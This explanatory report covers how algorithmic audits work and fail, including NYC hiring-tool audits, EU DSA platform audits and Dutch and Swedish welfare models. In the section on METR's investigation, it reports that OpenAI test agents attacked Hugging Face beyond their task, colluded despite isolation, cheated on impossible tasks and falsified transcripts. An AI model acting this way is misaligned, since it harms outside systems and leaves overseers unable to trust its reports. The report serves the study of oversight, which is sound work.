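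These figures can't show what share of employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

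Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but if a published ratio suggests discrimination, it could help applicants or federal authorities win a larger sum in court. Still, the law changed the behavior of at least one employer, which told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

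### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. The auditors had mostly worked from selection figures. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's software and training data.

Employers published some unfavourable results, with at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits. But readers could learn little about the employer from many of the numbers. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. If there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data instead. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the test data produced exactly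 the same selection rate for every group.

Missing data were a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their sex or race, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Suppose that 25 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 125 women, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The figure fell to 28% when they replaced the extreme assumption that everyone who didn't answer belonged to one group with the assumption that these people had the same mix of groups as those who answered.

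The researchers could rarely follow a tool over time. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed or because different people had applied. Some employers and auditors erased the previous audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Of the 25 audit reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a follow-up report in 2024.

### The State Comptroller's review

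In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

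The department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditors' independence and their data. The department had taken the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its check could not find employers that had published no audit.

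The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train its staff, check audits more thoroughly and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most of the test complaints never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt still expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it.

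None of the accepted changes removes the employers' discretion. A future law could require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement listing its hiring tools and its reasons for treating any of them as not covered by the law. An agency could then check a sample of the statements, and filing a false one would itself be a violation.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. The platform hires the auditor and must give it access to all relevant data, including data on its algorithms. The auditor checks dozens of obligations, such as handling complaints, explaining recommendations and assessing risks to society. It then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (*Auditing Recommender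 Systems*, 2023). Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform publishes the report with its response.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
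| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports adverse or qualified opinions on 18 of the 19 services in the first year, while KPMG's percentage works out to 16. The difference probably comes from how unclear or missing overall opinions were counted.

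An audit's overall opinion is a poor guide to a platform's conduct. In 2025, X (formerly Twitter) received a negative overall opinion because of the number of European Commission investigations into it, although it received no negative opinion on any single obligation. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

The share of negative opinions on single obligations fell from 11% to 6%, which probably reflects some progress. But the three percentages add up to 100 without the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so the negative share also falls when an auditor withholds an opinion that would have been negative, even if the platform hasn't improved.

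### Who decides what the law means

The Digital Services Act uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without giving numbers, so somebody has to define them before an auditor can test compliance with them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook had defined a "timely" answer to a user's complaint as one given within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as doing so seven times in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours.

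An auditor who accepts these definitions can only check whether Facebook follows its own rules. Holznagel argues that auditors must interpret the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. The auditors have a partial defence, because the EU's detailed rules require them to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel takes this requirement to cover how compliance is measured, not what the law means. That seems the better reading, because the auditors' duty is to assess compliance with the Act.

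He also found that EY, KPMG and Deloitte expressly gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms, even though how platforms recommend posts is one of the main reasons the EU wanted these audits. The firms did inspect some code and settings.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had tested the same three sets of obligations. One of them prohibits advertising based on profiling if the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Facebook and Instagram relied on the age the user had stated, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 counted as an adult. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure or method.

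TikTok's auditor, KPMG, wrote that it lacked the evidence to assess every change to the recommender systems during the year, and gave a negative conclusion. Auditors of the other platforms faced similar difficulties but gave positive conclusions. A ranking of the platforms based on these conclusions would therefore partly reflect how frank their auditors were. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four first-round reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests.

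### How X replaced a critical auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round of DSA audits to give negative opinions on how a platform assesses and reduces risks to society. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI found X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and content moderation affected these risks. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it.

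X declined to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the Commission was investigating the same matters and might reach a different view. It then hired another firm, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. BDO followed that advice, so its report gave no verdict on the matters FTI had criticised.

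The industry group's reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. But FTI had shown that an auditor could reach a conclusion during an investigation, and Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip obligations under investigation. Changing auditors is not wrong in itself, and other EU auditing rules require it from time to time. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, while its investigation into X's handling of risks continued.

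Platforms published the third round of audits in late 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) introduce a public library with an AI assistant that can search the reports and cite the exact page. This should make it easier to notice when an auditor drops an earlier criticism. The audits will also cover AI products. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026.

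### Welfare systems in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective impressions. The city suspended it after Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned of possible bias. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model file and its training data, which let them run the model on invented people and change one characteristic at a time. They reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could raise a person's risk score, and that the model was little better than random selection at finding people who had broken the rules.

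Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model and tested it for bias before using it. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers gave some training examples more weight to correct this. In a live trial in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an account in 2025, after the city shared its models, code and aggregated results.

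Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused to give journalists similar information about a model that selected benefit claims for investigation, because it feared that disclosure would help people cheat. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead used statistics from the agency's inspectorate and reported in 2024 that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes. Outsiders can therefore sometimes measure unequal results without the agency's help, but these journalists, unlike those in Rotterdam, couldn't test which inputs had caused them.

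### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The incident involved models under test, mainly an internal one, rather than a decision system in use. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

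Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned remedies or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

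At first, they received about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and provided more. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

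To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The bank's auditor uses the same method when she draws decision letters and looks for them in the log.

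The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, mainly to learn how the test scored them. The test contributed because an estimated 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found no larger falsifications but could not rule them out.

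The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an action it described was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

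### Redactions and criticism

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, but not a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the places marked in the text, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". One marked passage concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others.

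A statement like this is valuable because the investigators wrote it, and its absence from a later report would be a warning. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about what was important. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

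On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US, and wanted a law to impose these terms after serious incidents if companies won't agree to them. No law required this here, and Goyal and colleagues point out that the incident did not even trigger mandatory reporting in California, where developers have to report only a narrowly defined set of critical incidents.

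According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants future investigators to have more access, so that they can run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its causes. It sees narrower investigations as a way to give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation did this, since the public would otherwise have had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of its agents' reasoning. But it did not establish whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because that question was out of scope.

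### When the audited version is not the one in use

An audit may not describe a tool as it is currently used if it has no version number, relies on other organisations' data or predates the last update. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that every published audit include the tool's version, the date it was first used and the period the data cover, and that a public register keep old audits. No one has yet shown that such rules improve audits, but a register might have saved researchers some of the hundreds of hours they spent searching for audits in New York, leaving more time to analyse them.

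The evidence is better for testing a system while it is in use. Amsterdam's developers had corrected one bias before the trial, but a new one showed up only when the system handled real applications. Solarova and colleagues propose using simulated users to audit platforms that change constantly. An auditor could create one account for a 15-year-old and one for an adult, have both watch the same videos, compare the advertisements they receive, and repeat the test every week. The results can depend on small choices, such as how long each session lasts, so the auditor has to fix these in advance and report them.

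### When the scope leaves out the harm

New York requires auditors to compare a tool's results by sex and race, but not by age or disability. An employer's tool could therefore reject nearly every applicant over 50 and still get excellent audit results. It is a warning sign when an audit excludes a topic people have already complained about, such as the risks the Commission was investigating at X.

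Gerchick and colleagues want laws to cover more groups. An auditor can also list every exclusion and who asked for it, and request more data when she finds a gap. METR's experience suggests this can work, since the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after OpenAI responded to their objections. However, OpenAI gave them more data but did not widen the set of questions.

### When the company's answers are false

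Fairwashing means making a system look fairer to an auditor than it is, for example by giving the auditor the result from a different case. None of the audits described here proved that a company had done this deliberately, but many of the auditors would have had little chance of noticing if one had. Warning signs include results that are too even, such as identical selection rates for every group, and figures that disagree with another source.

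A company can mislead auditors without intending to. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts by saying that the accounts had commented on similar videos. The accounts had never commented on anything, but an auditor who read only TikTok's explanations would have believed them. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to researchers left out about half of its US users, which it called an error. A researcher had found the omission by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published.

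The remedy in both cases was a second source. Without one, the auditor needs to run the model herself, because predictions alone won't reveal substituted answers. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the model's parameters and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

### When the auditor depends on the client

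X's change of auditor shows that a client can respond to criticism by replacing its auditor. An auditor may also lack independence if its contract stops it from interpreting the rules, or if the client's fee makes up much of its income. Wright and colleagues note that research on air pollution has found false data from outside auditors as well as from the companies they audit.

Pollution auditing also offers some of the best evidence for a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and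 the factories went on to pollute less.

The researchers made these changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. A second auditor could recalculate approval rates or impact ratios from the same log, much as one could repeat a smoke measurement, but a judgement about fairness would be harder to repeat. An industry fund that assigned auditors to banks and paid for occasional repeat audits would be a reasonable first trial.

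### When nobody has to act on the findings

Local Law 144 requires an audit but does not require anyone to fix the problems it finds. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must respond to an auditor's recommendations, but X could refuse them as long as it gave its reasons. Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits affair also had warnings for years before they changed course. Signs that an organization is not acting on audit findings include the same finding in two consecutive reports and a response that promises a review without giving a date or naming the person responsible.

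The evidence that platforms fix the problems auditors find is mixed. KPMG counted no negative opinions on recommender systems in 2025, an improvement on the previous year. But 43% of that year's audit reports had a negative opinion on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. KPMG saw little evidence of lasting repairs in this area.

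Publishing audit results can lead companies to improve their systems even when no law requires it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for recognising a person's sex from a photograph. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the programs again, the companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies not named in the first study had error rates of about 31% and 23% for this group. The researchers could make this comparison because they repeated the same test, which an auditor can't do if the company changes the criteria or withdraws access.

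The bank's access agreement gives the auditor five days after each model change but doesn't require anyone to fix what she finds. The bank could add a clause requiring its credit risk committee to answer every finding in writing within 60 days and to name a person and a deadline for each repair. The auditor would then repeat the failed test on the next version of the model and send the result to the supervisor.
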